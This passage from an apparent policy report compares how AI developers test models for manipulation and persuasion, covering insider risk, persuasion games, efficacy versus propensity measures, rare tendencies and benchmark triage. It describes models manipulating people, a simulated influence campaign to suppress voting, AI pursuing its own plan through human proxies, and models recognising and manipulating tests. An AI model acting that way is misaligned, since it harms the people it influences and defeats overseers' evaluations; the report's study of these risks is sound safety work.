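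The companies also disagree about insiders, who matter most in Davidson and colleagues' scenario. Once AI can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends that developers restrict what even their own chief executives can do with it. It also recommends that developers make a strong case that nobody has deliberately trained dangerous goals into the models. Google DeepMind considers its existing controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, enough to deal with insiders who misuse models for weapons, hacking or manipulation. Background checks do little to protect against a company's leaders, because they decide who gets checked.

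No capability level can fully cover gradual handover, because the handover depends on what people delegate. Anthropic comes closest to covering it, since one of its thresholds depends partly on how heavily people rely on AI systems and how much sensitive material those systems can access.

### How testers measure manipulation

When OpenAI was tracking persuasion, it had models write replies to posts on a Reddit forum where people had invited others to change their minds. It also had them play games against other models. In one, a model tried to get a donation from its opponent, and in another it tried to trick its opponent into saying a secret word.

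Games in which a model stands in for a person are inexpensive and easy to repeat, but their results may not hold for real people. In the MindGames experiments, o3 did badly against a simple program but well against people in the same situation. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind, so tests with simulated people can't fully measure it.

The researchers ran fuller tests in their own experiments at Google DeepMind. Participants rated their position before and after at least five rounds of messages with the model, then had two chances to act on it, one of which involved money. This measured how often an attempt at influence works, which the researchers call efficacy. They measured propensity separately, by counting manipulative tactics in the transcripts.

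The number of tactics a model used did not consistently predict success, so a company can't rely on it as an early warning, even though counting tactics is much easier than recruiting thousands of participants. King (2026) adds in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that success in one subject did not predict success in another. A company that tests a model on investments therefore can't assume the results apply to medical advice.

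Researchers also can't ethically try to ruin participants to find out whether a model could, so Akbulut and colleagues used small stakes. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause significant harm or are likely to, so the tests measure something milder than the law forbids. King writes that Google DeepMind next plans to study sound, images, video and models that can take actions.

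*Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes an Anthropic evaluation in which Claude Mythos Preview ran influence campaigns on simulated social media, where it had to cope with moderators and opponents. One campaign aimed to discourage people from voting. The evaluation tests planning as well as persuasion, so it is closer to what a real campaign requires than a test of persuasion alone, though the voters were not real.

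### Capability tests and propensity tests

Anthropic ran this test on a version of the model that had less training to refuse harmful requests. When OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities, it also uses versions that almost never refuse. Both companies want to know what a determined person could get the model to do, which refusals would hide.

Capability matters most for mass persuasion and coups, where people supply the bad intentions. A model with no tendency to manipulate anyone could still be dangerous if someone bypassed its safeguards. The other safeguards then matter as much as the model's character.

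When an AI pursues its own plan or recruits human proxies, propensity matters as much as capability, because the AI must have a goal that its developers didn't intend. A test for these scenarios has to leave the model free to behave well or badly. Google DeepMind's experiment comes closer to this in the version that gave the model a hidden goal but didn't instruct it to manipulate, though the researchers still chose the goal.

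Tests may also miss dangerous tendencies that are rare. Suppose a model tries to manipulate its user in one of every 10,000 conversations. There is a 90% chance that a test of 1,000 conversations would include no attempts, but a product with 100 million conversations a day would have about 10,000 attempts a day. A model might also recognise the test and behave better than usual. Anthropic concedes that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing.

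A good result on a test of whether a model can manipulate people can't make up for a missing result on whether it chooses to, or vice versa. A model's tendencies matter less if it can't manipulate people even when it tries, but the next version may be more capable. If a model can manipulate people but never chooses to, its safety depends on that tendency not changing and on who controls the model.

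### Whether general benchmarks would give warning

Google DeepMind tests a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its first release. For later versions, it checks whether the model has become materially more capable, using factors such as the model's size, origins and general benchmark scores. It may also run lighter versions of the dangerous-capability tests. It repeats the full assessment only if the added capability could undermine its earlier reasons for considering the model safe.

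Using general benchmarks to choose which models get a full manipulation test saves a lot of work if social skill follows general ability. Suppose a company fully tests only the models that score above average on general benchmarks, and that both kinds of score follow bell curves. If the two scores are unrelated, the company will skip half of the models in the top tenth for manipulation. With a correlation of 0.5, it will skip about 16% of them, and with a correlation of 0.8, fewer than 2%.

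The results on persuasion suggest that a company shouldn't use general benchmarks to judge how persuasive a model is. Post-training aimed at persuasion can make even a small model much more persuasive, and its scores on those benchmarks might hardly change.

General benchmarks are probably a better guide to strategic deception than to persuasion. The models that won at Diplomacy and Werewolf were also among the best at mathematics and programming, although they played only against other models. General benchmarks may therefore give earlier warning of an AI that could carry out its own plan than of one that propagandists could use. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the tests under the company's voluntary policy cover weapons, automated AI research and misalignment. A separate persuasion test would add the most information about risks that these tests cover least, such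 as use by propagandists.

If social skill is separate from general ability, companies could also limit it separately. For example, they could train models to prove theorems without rewarding them for changing people's minds. If social skill comes with general ability, this would achieve little, and people would need limits that work however persuasive the model is. The hospital could let its AI draft the budget and answer questions in open meetings, but bar it from sending private messages to committee members before a vote.
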